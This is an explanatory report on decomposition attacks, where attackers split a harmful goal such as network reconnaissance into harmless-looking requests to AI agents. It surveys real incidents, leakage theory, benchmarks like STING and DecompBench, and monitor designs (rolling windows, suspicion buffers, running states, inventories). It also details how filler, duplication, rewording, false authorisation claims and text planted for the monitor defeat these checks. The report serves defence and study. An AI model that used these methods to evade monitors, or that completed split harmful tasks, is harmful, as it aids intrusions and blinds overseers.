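GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist, had sub-agents examine systems before and after logging in. The activist used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use an AI service, and rotated them so that the requests mixed with those of the keys' real owners. The AI provider would then see reconnaissance coming from a legitimate customer's account.

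Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, appear to have collected bug-bounty reports to learn about particular targets. One of them claimed to have received genuine bounties from two companies that they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, even proof that this person had taken part in a bug bounty would not have shown honest intentions.

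The same affiliates searched for access tokens in many places, including AI agents their victims had deployed. This is one of the few signs in the published cases that attackers look for information in companies' own agents.

### What threat reports leave out

All these cases became public because someone detected the attacker or the attacker made a mistake. An AI provider can study only the accounts it has noticed, and it sees only what happens on its own service. Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts with too little detail to analyse, and Anthropic says its September cases are notable and novel rather than typical. A patient attacker who sent a few ordinary requests from several accounts would be less likely to appear in either report.

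Outside researchers mostly find careless attackers. Aur0ra left a server open to the internet. The amateur in the OALABS case kept his files on a hacked server whose owner knew the researchers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers in Latin America had left their prompt history and scripts exposed. In October 2026, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a similar find on seven servers. These logs may make attackers as a whole look clumsier than they are, because researchers are less likely to find the logs of attackers who secure their servers.

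The companies that publish these cases also have reasons to choose striking ones, which affects which cases the public hears about. The security start-up Gambit found the Mexican logs while testing new ways to observe hackers online. It released its research alongside news of $61 million in funding, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). These incentives don't make the logs less authentic, and in the Aur0ra case Reuters itself reviewed parts of the chat data and identified six of the victims.

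Recorded attacks can also make cover stories look more effective than they are, because there is usually no break-in to investigate when an agent refuses and the attacker gives up. But a provider can think a refusal stopped an attack when the attacker has only gone elsewhere. Cisco Talos saw a Spanish-speaking attacker switch to a model without safeguards and continue after another model refused to help. Results may also differ for newer models. Aur0ra's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models in the September cases.

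The cases show that attackers split up their work and claim permission they don't have, and that this has worked against real organisations. They can't show how often it works, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unnoticed. They also can't show how many harmless users make the same requests, which a defender would need to know to estimate false alarms. For a company's own help-desk agent, much of the missing evidence would be in the company's logs, which the AI provider and outside researchers don't normally see.

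## Why a filter that reads one request at a time misses the series

The intruder and the on-call engineer can send the help-desk agent identical questions, so a per-request filter must treat them alike. Making the filter more accurate doesn't change this, and making it stricter mostly hurts the engineer.

### A harmful goal without a harmful request

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition of a decomposition attack. The attacker has a harmful goal *h* and splits it into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, which satisfy two conditions:

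- Together, *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ are enough to achieve *h*.
- For every *i* from 1 to *k*, *q*ᵢ alone is not enough to achieve *h*.

A per-request filter is then a function *f* of a single request. Suppose *f* blocks exactly the requests that achieve a harmful goal by themselves. It allows all *k* requests, by the second condition, so the attacker gets every answer. Each decision is correct by the filter's own rule, but the requests are harmful only as a set, and the filter evaluates them one at a time.

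If the operator told the filter to block some of the pieces anyway, it would block them for everyone, because *f* returns the same result for the same text, whoever sends it. A rule that stops an intruder from learning the service account also stops the engineer. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that better classification of the current request cannot remove this ambiguity. They collected honest requests for the same pieces of code that attackers needed, and filters that scored only the current request did no better than guessing at telling the honest requests from the attackers'.

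The definition describes a split in which no piece reveals the goal. A careless attacker may leave traces of the goal in one piece, and a good filter may catch that piece. Reconnaissance takes less skill to disguise because its questions are already routine.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues described the problem in *LLM Censorship* (2023), before agents were common, and called these requests mosaic prompts. In their example, someone asks in separate conversations for functions that are harmless alone but together make up ransomware. They argued that no filter could guarantee safety without severely restricting the model, for instance to a list of pre-approved answers. They said providers should instead rely on security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

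The same problem arose earlier in databases. Organisations published records with the names removed, and researchers identified people from unusual combinations of the remaining details, sometimes with help from other sources. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies methods from that privacy research to language models.

### Measuring what an answer leaks

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants to become more certain of the answer to a forbidden question, and can use permitted outputs to do so. Most jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, are attacks of the first kind, while reconnaissance through harmless-looking questions is the second.

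Success for an inferential adversary is a matter of degree, so the paper measures it with a quantity called impermissible information leakage:

leakage = *p*(after) × log( *p*(after) / *p*(before) )

*p*(before) is the probability the attacker gives to the correct answer before the conversation, and *p*(after) is the probability afterwards. With the logarithm alone, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would score the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final probability makes the second rise count 100 times as much.

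Suppose an intruder wants to know which of eight hosts holds the customer database. The agent lists each host's inventory number in one answer and gives the database server's inventory number in another. Either answer alone leaves the intruder with a one-in-eight guess, so its leakage is zero. Together they identify the host, so their combined leakage is 1 × log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A filter that measured each answer separately would miss this leakage even if its measurements were perfect.

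An operator can't know in advance exactly what a model will reply, so the paper averages over the possible replies to get the expected leakage. A defence satisfies the (*k*, ε) bound if the expected leakage from any *k* requests is at most ε, whatever the attacker believed beforehand (within a specified range of beliefs). Checking every possible set of *k* requests is impractical. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start with a defence that limits each single answer to ε and show how the leakage adds up:

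expected leakage from *k* answers ≤ *k*ε + dependence between the answers

The last term measures how strongly each answer depends on the earlier ones, given the information the attacker wants. If the answers are independent given that information, the term is zero and the total grows at most in proportion to the number of requests. In the database example, *k*ε is zero and the last term accounts for all 3 bits. A limit on each answer controls only the first term, so it can fail completely when the answers reveal more together than they do separately.

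### A defence that withholds answers at random

The paper's proposed defence, randomised response, comes from a method for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The system returns the model's real answer with probability *t*, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The probability is

*t* = min( ε / *L*, 1 )

where *L* is the largest expected leakage that any single request could cause.

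For example, an operator might accept a total leakage of 0.5 bits over ten requests. If the answers are independent, each may leak up to 0.05 bits. If the worst single answer would leak 0.5 bits, then *t* is 0.1 and nine out of ten requests get an empty reply. The system's expected usefulness to honest users also falls to 10% of what it was. The bound limits only the average leakage, so an attacker who sends a single question still has a one-in-ten chance of getting the full answer.

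Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that meets the bound limits what honest users can learn. They can still learn a lot if their question has little to do with what the attacker wants to know, but the closer the two are, the less the defence can tell them. This restricts the help available to an on-call engineer, whose questions are close to an attacker's.

An operator could not easily run this defence, because calculating *L* requires knowing every forbidden question and what attackers already believe. The theory is more useful for explaining why the drawback is unavoidable.

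The paper also includes an experiment on chatbots, in which a small attacking model put sub-questions to a larger, filtered model to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting leaked 0.95 on average in biology, while PAIR, an established automated jailbreak, leaked 0.43. Splitting also set off the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. In chemistry, the difference between the two methods was smaller and, with Mistral-7B, not statistically significant.

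### The cost of a stricter filter

An operator might accept some false alarms and lower the level of suspicion at which the filter blocks a request. Suppose 5% of legitimate requests look at least as suspicious as a preparatory one, and the filter blocks at that level. A session contains many requests, and each one can trigger a false alarm. If each legitimate request has an independent 5% chance of being blocked, the filter will interrupt about 40% of legitimate ten-request sessions (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

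| Legitimate requests blocked | Sessions of 5 interrupted | Sessions of 10 interrupted | Sessions of 20 interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Some people's work looks suspicious all day, so real requests are not independent. The filter would therefore interrupt fewer sessions overall, but it would keep interrupting the same people, many of them security staff.

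In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Borges, Price and Levinson (2026) found this pattern in models' own refusals, using 2,390 real examples from a US competition in which student teams defend networks. Models refused defensive requests that contained security keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused requests for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them) most often, at 43.8%. At that rate, again assuming independence, a defender who sends three such requests has an 82% chance of at least one refusal. Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more likely, although attackers in the Cisco Talos logs often succeeded with the same claim.

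An attacker who needs ten answers, each with a 5% chance of being blocked, has a 40% chance of losing at least one, but can reword the blocked request. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a filter based on the words of the current request held attackers to a success rate of 8.75% when they had one attempt at each piece, but a single retry raised the rate to 98.75%.

Rewording would not help against a filter that identified exactly what each request provides. Sun and colleagues calculated how many honest requests such a filter would block. They used 91 harmful programming tasks, which together needed 365 pieces of functionality, and 11,393 honest requests for those pieces. To stop a task, the filter has to block one of its pieces every time anyone asks for it. Even if it always chose the piece with the fewest honest requests, stopping all 91 tasks would mean turning away 1,998 honest requests,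 or 17.5%. Stopping a quarter of the tasks would mean turning away 2.2% of honest requests.

A system that could not tell users apart did no better. It pooled everyone's requests and refused one only when it completed a set. This stopped every attack but also refused 22% to 25% of the honest requests. These percentages are shares of the requests that overlap with an attack, not of all traffic, and the tasks were synthetic. On a help-desk agent, though, requests for host names and version numbers could make up much of the traffic.

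### STING: splitting a task over a conversation

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with STING, an automated attacker developed with the Swiss university EPFL. STING has four parts, each run by a language model. The first invents an innocent persona and divides the harmful goal into phases, and the second talks to the agent. After each reply, the other two check whether the agent refused and whether it completed the phase. If the agent refused, STING changes its approach and tries again.

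The researchers took 44 harmful goals from an existing test called AgentHarm and used four wordings of each, which gave 176 scenarios. STING could try up to ten plans per scenario, each with up to ten turns. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out.

| Agent's model | Score with a single prompt | Score with STING | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
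| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 107% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 102% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 11% |

These increases can't be attributed to splitting alone. STING also used cover stories and responded to refusals, and its score for each scenario is the best of up to ten plans, whereas the single-prompt score comes from one attempt. Extra turns alone are not enough to raise scores, since an older multi-turn method designed for chatbots scored lower than single prompts on all five models, even with up to five plans.

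The quality of the plan seems to matter most. STING's average score against Qwen3-Next fell from 69.7 to 58.8 when it used a weaker planner as well as weaker models in its other roles. Weakening only the other roles made little difference. The stronger planner also divided tasks more cleanly, with less overlap between the tools that different phases used.

Half of the prompts named the tools that the agent should use, and harmful completion was 8.5% higher on average with those prompts. A list of an agent's tools, which an attacker could get through reconnaissance, therefore had modest value.

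The researchers also tried several defences on Qwen3-Next. Prompt Guard, which checks each user message for signs of a jailbreak or planted instructions, reduced harmful completion in English by only 3.8%, because a calm request for one routine step contains neither sign. OpenAI's moderation service, applied to both sides of the conversation, reduced it by 12.5%. A short instruction to refuse if the request or the conversation so far revealed a harmful plan reduced it by 38.9%, but lowered performance on harmless tasks by about 6%. The researchers left another filter, Llama Guard, out of the main comparison because it rejected 47.2% of harmless prompts.

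Changing the language of the attacks made little consistent difference. The team ran them in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Gemini 3 Flash's average scores, for example, ranged only from 50.6 to 53.2. Earlier studies of chatbots had found weaker safeguards in languages with less training data.

In an article for EPFL, Petersen reports that attacks could become much more successful when the attacker switched languages partway through. The paper's figures come from separate runs, each in one language, so they don't directly measure the effect of switching. They count a scenario as a success if any of its seven runs succeeded. By that measure, the rate for GPT-5.1 rose from 44% in English to 77%, but seven runs would offer more chances to succeed than one even if all were in English.

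### DecompBench: splitting a task across fresh conversations

An instruction to consider the conversation can't help if every step arrives in a new conversation. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this case in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with a benchmark called DecompBench. They cleared the agent's history after each step, as if a different person had sent the next one. Only the agent's earlier changes, such as files and database entries, carried over.

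DecompBench has 253 harmful tasks set in a company's systems, including a database, a code repository and file storage. The researchers built the tasks from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions. The most common label in the catalogue was discovery, which covers 91 actions, such as listing services or directories. A language model split each task into three to nine instructions. Three filter models read the instructions one at a time and judged about 97% of them harmless.

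| Agent's model | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

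A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its steps, so the refusal rate per instruction was even lower. No agent completed a task after refusing one of its steps.

Agents completed more tasks after splitting because they refused less and because the steps were easier than the whole task. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, yet its completion rate doubled after splitting. A small model with its safety training removed refused none of the whole tasks but also completed none of them. An attacker therefore gains from splitting only if a capable model carries out the steps.

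The model that split the tasks also received a description of the company's systems, including the names of files, database tables and users. A real outsider would first have to learn those names, possibly by asking the agent. DecompBench therefore measures what someone can do after successful reconnaissance, and its rates are probably too high for someone who starts with no information.

Kumar and Maple (2026) found a similar gap in coding assistants in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*. The assistants produced harmful material over the stages of an ordinary programming job, though they had looked much safer in chat refusal tests.

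### Models that resist splitting

Some models are harder to exploit in this way. In DecompBench, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol refused split tasks more than twice as often as their smaller counterparts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and their completion rates were at least 20 percentage points lower. But refusals accounted for only 26% of Opus 5's failures and 32% of GPT-5.6-sol's. In the rest, the agents attempted the task but made mistakes, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. These mistakes are unreliable protection, since a later version may not make them.

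Gemini 3 Flash's score increased only slightly under STING because it was already the highest of the five models with a single prompt, so splitting had less to add. The small increase is therefore not a sign of resistance. There is better evidence of resistance in GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still had the lowest scores after the full attack.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of refusals. The researchers divided each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-looking questions and asked every question in a separate conversation. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11% of the questions outright, the highest rate of the eight models tested. If those refusals were independent, about 44% of the goals would have had at least one of their five questions refused. The researchers also combined each model's answers and had other models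 judge how useful the results would be for the harmful goal. The judges rated DeepSeek's combined answers as comparatively less harmful, which fits its refusal rate.

Partial refusals were less effective. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the questions outright but partially refused another 19.2%, more than any other model. Its combined answers still compared well with those of other models in usefulness to an attacker. Liao and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise a risk and still supply usable fragments.

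In this test, the larger models in Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family refused outright more often than the smaller ones in the same family, but their combined answers tended to be more useful for the harmful goal. Better answers to the questions they did answer seem to have outweighed the extra refusals.

Across all eight models, 90% of the answers contained no refusal. When a model did refuse, it had seen no earlier questions, so something in the question itself, such as a sensitive subject, must have triggered the refusal. A question about where a service keeps its logs contains much less that could trigger one.

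## Linking requests across turns, sessions and accounts

A monitor has no grounds to act on a question about where a service keeps its logs until it can compare the question with other requests. For that comparison, an operator has to decide what to record, which records to link and how much history to keep.

### What to record

The record should contain the agent's answers and tool calls as well as the user's requests, because a request shows only what the user wanted to know. When the help-desk agent answers a question about the version by pasting a full status report, the user learns three facts, but a monitor that reads only requests counts one. If the diagnostic fails, the same monitor counts a fact that the user never got.

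Refused requests are also worth keeping. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of refused requests, since they suggest that someone is rewording a request until it works. It also recommends tracking rapid shifts in a session, such as a move from general questions to running code or reading sensitive data. Both signals are more useful for detecting an attacker who escalates than one who collects routine facts.

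The record should also include the source of each disclosed value. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes how a secret can leave a company with nothing to mark it as coming from a protected source. The secret enters one session as a configuration setting, becomes ordinary prose in a later session's weekly digest, and leaves the company attached to a status update.

### What to link by

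An attacker can evade a monitor that links requests only within a session by opening a new session. Other ways of linking requests work across sessions, but each can group requests from unrelated people.

| Link | How an attacker can break it | Whom it can join by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Start another session | Almost nobody |
| Account | Open or steal another account | People who share a login, or an account's owner and a thief |
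| Payment method | Use another card or someone else's API key | Everyone whose employer pays a single bill |
| Device | Use another machine | People who share a computer |
| Network address | Connect through another network | Everyone in the same office |

Most of the research links requests by account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that this is a reasonable starting point because switching accounts takes effort and may itself look unusual. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, suggest linking by payment method, device, login token and network address, which would make it harder for attackers to avoid being linked by using several accounts, but they leave testing this to future work. Payment details would not have helped much against GTG-50029, the activist who rotated stolen API keys, because each key led back to its real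 owner.

Employees can't easily open second accounts on a company's own help-desk agent, so the bigger risk there is a stolen password. If the on-call engineer asked three of the six questions last week and an intruder asks the other three today, the account's history will look as if one person asked all six. Recording which device sent each request would separate the two. It makes sense to store several identifiers with each request and compare the history for each one. The agent's own software has to attach them, since the Model Context Protocol no longer gives tool servers a session to refer to.

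Researchers have tried five main ways of keeping the linked history:

| Design | What the monitor keeps | How the stored history grows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Every message | With every message |
| Rolling window | The latest messages | Stops at a fixed number |
| Buffer | The messages with the highest suspicion scores | Stops at a fixed number |
| Running state | A set of numbers that each message updates | Does not grow |
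| Inventory | A list of what the user has obtained | Does not grow unless the operator lengthens the list |

### Reading the whole conversation

The most direct design rereads the conversation whenever something new appears in it. Anthropic uses a version of this in its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on synthetic examples that follow a written set of rules. The previous generation had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past these classifiers in two ways. They scattered the pieces of a question through a longer text, or they had the model swap sensitive terms for innocent ones, so that the answer made sense only next to the question.

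Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that judges each answer as the model writes it, using the conversation as context. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in about 226,000 attempts on the new one. That is roughly half the rate, though from very few cases. The new classifier also cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the computing needed, the team added a linear probe that screens exchanges before a larger classifier reads them. The probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity, scores every exchange, and the classifier reads only those that score high. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system needed about 40 times less computing than the single classifier.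 Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

These results are strong, but they may not carry over to reconnaissance, because every target question concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A successful attack of that kind puts forbidden content somewhere in the conversation, where a classifier can find it, whereas six answers about a server contain nothing forbidden. An operator who rents a model from another company can't use a probe, which needs access to the model's internals, but can still run a check that takes little compute before one that takes more.

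Pramod and colleagues measured monitors of AI agents by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random attack above a random harmless case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On split tasks, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.904, and one that saw the whole conversation had 0.960. The first monitor rated only the agent's current action, while the second judged the intent of all the tasks together. A monitor that saw the whole conversation but rated only the current action had an AUC of 0.952, so most of the improvement came from the added context.

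A monitor that reads everything also reads any text an attacker has written to influence it. Azarafrooz's test set includes attacks whose turns look harmless separately but form an instruction to the monitor when joined into one log. In others, the attacker ends by telling the reviewer that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill.

### A rolling window

A rolling window keeps only the latest messages, which reduces the computation needed and can improve detection. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as monitors, giving them either the full conversation or the last five turns. They scored each by F1, which combines recall (the share of attacks a monitor flags) with precision (the share of its alarms that are real attacks). The shorter history raised Llama Guard 4's F1 from 0.42 to 0.51 and GPT-5 nano's from 0.58 to 0.65. It made little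 or no difference to the other two. Some context helps, as Pramod and colleagues found, but a long harmless lead-up can make the few messages that matter harder to spot.

However, a window drops the oldest requests, and an attacker controls how far apart the revealing ones are. Suppose a monitor watches the help-desk agent with a window of five requests, and the user asks the six questions in the order of the original table. When the sixth question (what the agent must refuse) arrives, the first (where the logs are) has just left the window. Those two facts form one of the three marked pairs, so the monitor misses that pair. If the user puts four unrelated questions between each of the six, the window never contains two of them, and the monitor misses all three pairs.

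Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found the same weakness in a window that followed each user across sessions and could hold just under 100 requests. It worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones, they pushed the earlier harmful requests out. A longer window makes the attacker send more harmless requests, but these are easy to produce.

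### A buffer of the most suspicious messages

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore tried keeping the most suspicious-looking messages instead of the most recent ones. Their test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, uses biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse, that capable models without such training can answer, and that weak models get wrong. An attacker with a weak model would gain from splitting such a question into pieces and asking a strong model each one. Only about 1% of the 4,800 candidate questions met all three criteria.

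The team first measured how well a filter detected the pieces individually. Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter, had an AUC of 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these to 0.76 and 0.89. Split requests were still much harder to detect than jailbreaks, even though this training favoured the defender, who would rarely have samples from the attacker's exact method.

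To fill the buffer, the trained filter scored each of a user's 10 to 400 requests, and the monitor kept the 30 highest-scoring ones. A language model then read these and judged whether the user was harmful. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. Collecting the evidence seems to help most when the judge can work out how the requests relate to each other.

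Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues report that harmless filler could still significantly raise the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a monitor wrongly flags) for every classifier they tried. Filler can also push pieces of an attack out of the buffer. An AUC of 0.76 means that a random harmless request outscores a random piece of an attack 24% of the time. Among 125 harmless requests, about 30 would outscore a typical piece, which is enough to fill the buffer. The harmless requests in this test were close in subject to the harmful ones, so everyday filler would probably have less effect. On a help-desk agent, though, an attacker's questions are everyday requests, so the buffer would have little basis for keeping them over anyone else's.

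Azarafrooz compared showing a monitor the full history with showing it only a buffer of selected messages. His test set, CSTM-Bench, has 26 attacks spread over several sessions and 28 harmless histories, half of which imitate the pattern of an attack. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each history one session at a time, as a complete log, or through a buffer of the 50 messages that a formula ranked as most unusual. In a second version of the test, a stronger model reworded suspicious sessions to get them past the session-by-session monitor.

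| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary histories | False alarms, attack-like histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A buffer of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The complete log did worse than the buffer although it contained more information. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so lack of room doesn't explain the result. The rewording often presented a session as approved work, much like the cover stories in the Cisco Talos logs. The rewording was designed to get past the session-by-session monitor, but it got past the monitor with the complete log about as often.

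One of the 26 attacks was a mosaic attack, which is reconnaissance through many harmless questions. The monitor that read the complete log missed it in both versions, and the monitor that used the buffer caught it in both. But the session-by-session monitor also caught it both times, so at least one session must have looked suspicious by itself, which would not happen with six routine questions. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat all the results as directional because the samples are small and he used first-draft prompts and models from a single company.

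### A compressed running state

A monitor can also discard the messages and keep a set of numbers that each new message updates. DeepContext is a monitor of this kind. It converts the user's latest message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses that list to update a state of 2,048 numbers. The update is

new state = (1 − *z*) × old state + *z* × candidate

The candidate is a proposed new state, computed from the message and the old state. The network also computes *z*, a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much each number in the state changes. A final classifier takes both the new state and the latest message as input, so a blatant request can still trigger an alarm by itself.

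Under this formula, filler could gradually erase the evidence. If *z* were 0.1 for each of 20 harmless messages, only 12% of the original state would remain (0.9²⁰). The network can learn to set *z* close to zero for irrelevant messages, which would leave the state almost unchanged. It's unclear from the published tests how well it does this over a long history, because the attacks had a median of 7 turns and a maximum of 49.

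Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on about 437,000 conversations and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. It had an F1 of 0.84, with a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.86. The best of the nine other systems they tried had an F1 of 0.67. DeepContext took an average of 4.24 turns to detect the attacks it caught, and 19 milliseconds to process each turn.

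These results may overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. The harmless conversations came mostly from different collections than the attacks and were shorter, with a median of 4 turns, so the monitor may partly have learned to recognise the source or the length. All of the named authors work for Highflame, which plans to build more security tools on the system. The paper also gives two speeds for one competitor, Granite Guardian (125 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn), so its comparison with that system is unreliable.

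DeepContext looks for drift towards a forbidden request, but someone collecting facts about a server may never move towards one. Its state is also built only from the user's messages, so it has no direct record of what the agent disclosed.

Two related designs come closer to what detecting reconnaissance requires. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a state with named parts that track how far the topic has drifted, what the system has disclosed and whether its refusals are softening. Someone reviewing an alarm could interpret these more easily than 2,048 unlabelled numbers. *DreamGuard* (2026) updates its state from the agent's proposed actions before they run. It scores immediate danger and accumulated risk separately, and can pause an action that looks harmless alone but adds to a risky sequence.

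### An inventory of what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist. Experts first break each attack of concern into the components it requires. After every session, a language model reads the agent's outputs and marks each component 1 if the user obtained it and 0 if not. Magnet then merges the new marks with the user's earlier ones through a bitwise OR, which gives 1 wherever either list has a 1:

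*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the records of the separate sessions, and *V* is the user's inventory. Isak and Dressman chose to track what users obtain instead of what they seem to intend, because users can disguise their intentions.

For the help-desk agent, the record needs six digits, which stand in order for the log location, service account, software version, hosts, addresses and refusals. Suppose one account has four sessions in a week:

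| Session | What the agent disclosed | Session record | Inventory | Marked pair completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A status report with the version, account and log location | 111000 | 111000 | Version and account |
| Tuesday | The log location again | 100000 | 111000 | None |
| Wednesday | Nothing, because the diagnostic failed | 000000 | 111000 | None |
| Thursday | What the agent must refuse | 000001 | 111001 | Log location and refusals |

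To check for a pair, the monitor compares the inventory with a pattern such as 011000 (account and version) and looks for a 1 in both places. Repeated questions don't change the result, and neither would hundreds of unrelated sessions between Monday and Thursday, provided the language model marked them correctly. Magnet itself raises an alarm when a user has a chosen share of the components of any listed attack, rather than checking pairs.

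Isak and Dressman also tested whether separate sessions help attackers. They split two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into steps and gave them to nine models over 1,080 runs. They counted a run as successful if it produced at least half the items on a scoring list. The average success rate was 18.7% when one message contained every step, 26% when the steps came as separate turns of a conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

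They then compared three detectors on 336 cases. The harmless ones were real chatbot conversations and attacks that had failed.

| Detector | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Inventory | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Linking sessions clearly helped, but the inventory did only slightly better than the buffer, which Isak and Dressman call compression. They describe the test set as balanced. If that means half of the cases were attacks, the inventory caught 126 of 168 attacks and the buffer caught 121.

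A duplication test gives stronger support for the inventory. Isak and Dressman copied one attack session's messages many times to see whether the copies would push other evidence out of the buffer.

| Copies | Recall of the buffer | Recall of the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The buffer's recall fell sharply at 20 copies, when copies of a single message could fill all 20 places. Below that it fluctuated, and at 15 copies it exceeded the inventory's. In theory, copies can't change the result of a bitwise OR, yet the inventory's recall varied by 11 percentage points. Some of that variation probably comes from the language model marking the same material differently, so a three-point lead elsewhere in the paper means little. An operator can defend a buffer against exact copies by deleting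 them, but reworded copies would be harder to catch.

The paper contradicts itself about whether surrounding an attack with harmless sessions weakens the buffer. According to the introduction, it does. But in a test that added more and more harmless sessions, the paper reports that all of the detectors were relatively unaffected. The test results are more reliable than the introduction, so Magnet's evidence against buffers concerns only duplication. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues did find that filler made their buffer less effective, but they used different attacks and scored messages differently.

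An inventory that keeps every entry forever will eventually raise false alarms about honest users, who also collect facts over time. Suppose an engineer has a 10% chance of learning each of the six facts in any given week, independently of the others. After four weeks, there is a 31% chance that the engineer's inventory contains at least one of the three marked pairs. After 26 weeks, the chance is 99.8%. Deleting entries after a month would prevent many of these false alarms, but it would also help an intruder who asks one question every five weeks. It might be better to delete an entry when the fact changes, since an old version number, for instance, is of little use once the company upgrades the software.

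### When the attacker has several accounts

All the designs described so far need some way to tell that two requests come from the same person. An intruder with two accounts could collect one fact from each of the three marked help-desk pairs with the first account and the other fact with the second, so neither account would complete a pair.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried linking requests by content instead. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, they built an attack in which one model plans a hacking task and gives small pieces of it to agents in separate accounts, describing each piece as routine engineering work. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

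Their defence works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into numbers that represent their meaning.
3. It places the request in a group with similar ones, whichever account they came from.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

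The last step is slow, but the other three are quick, so about 99% of traffic sees almost no delay.

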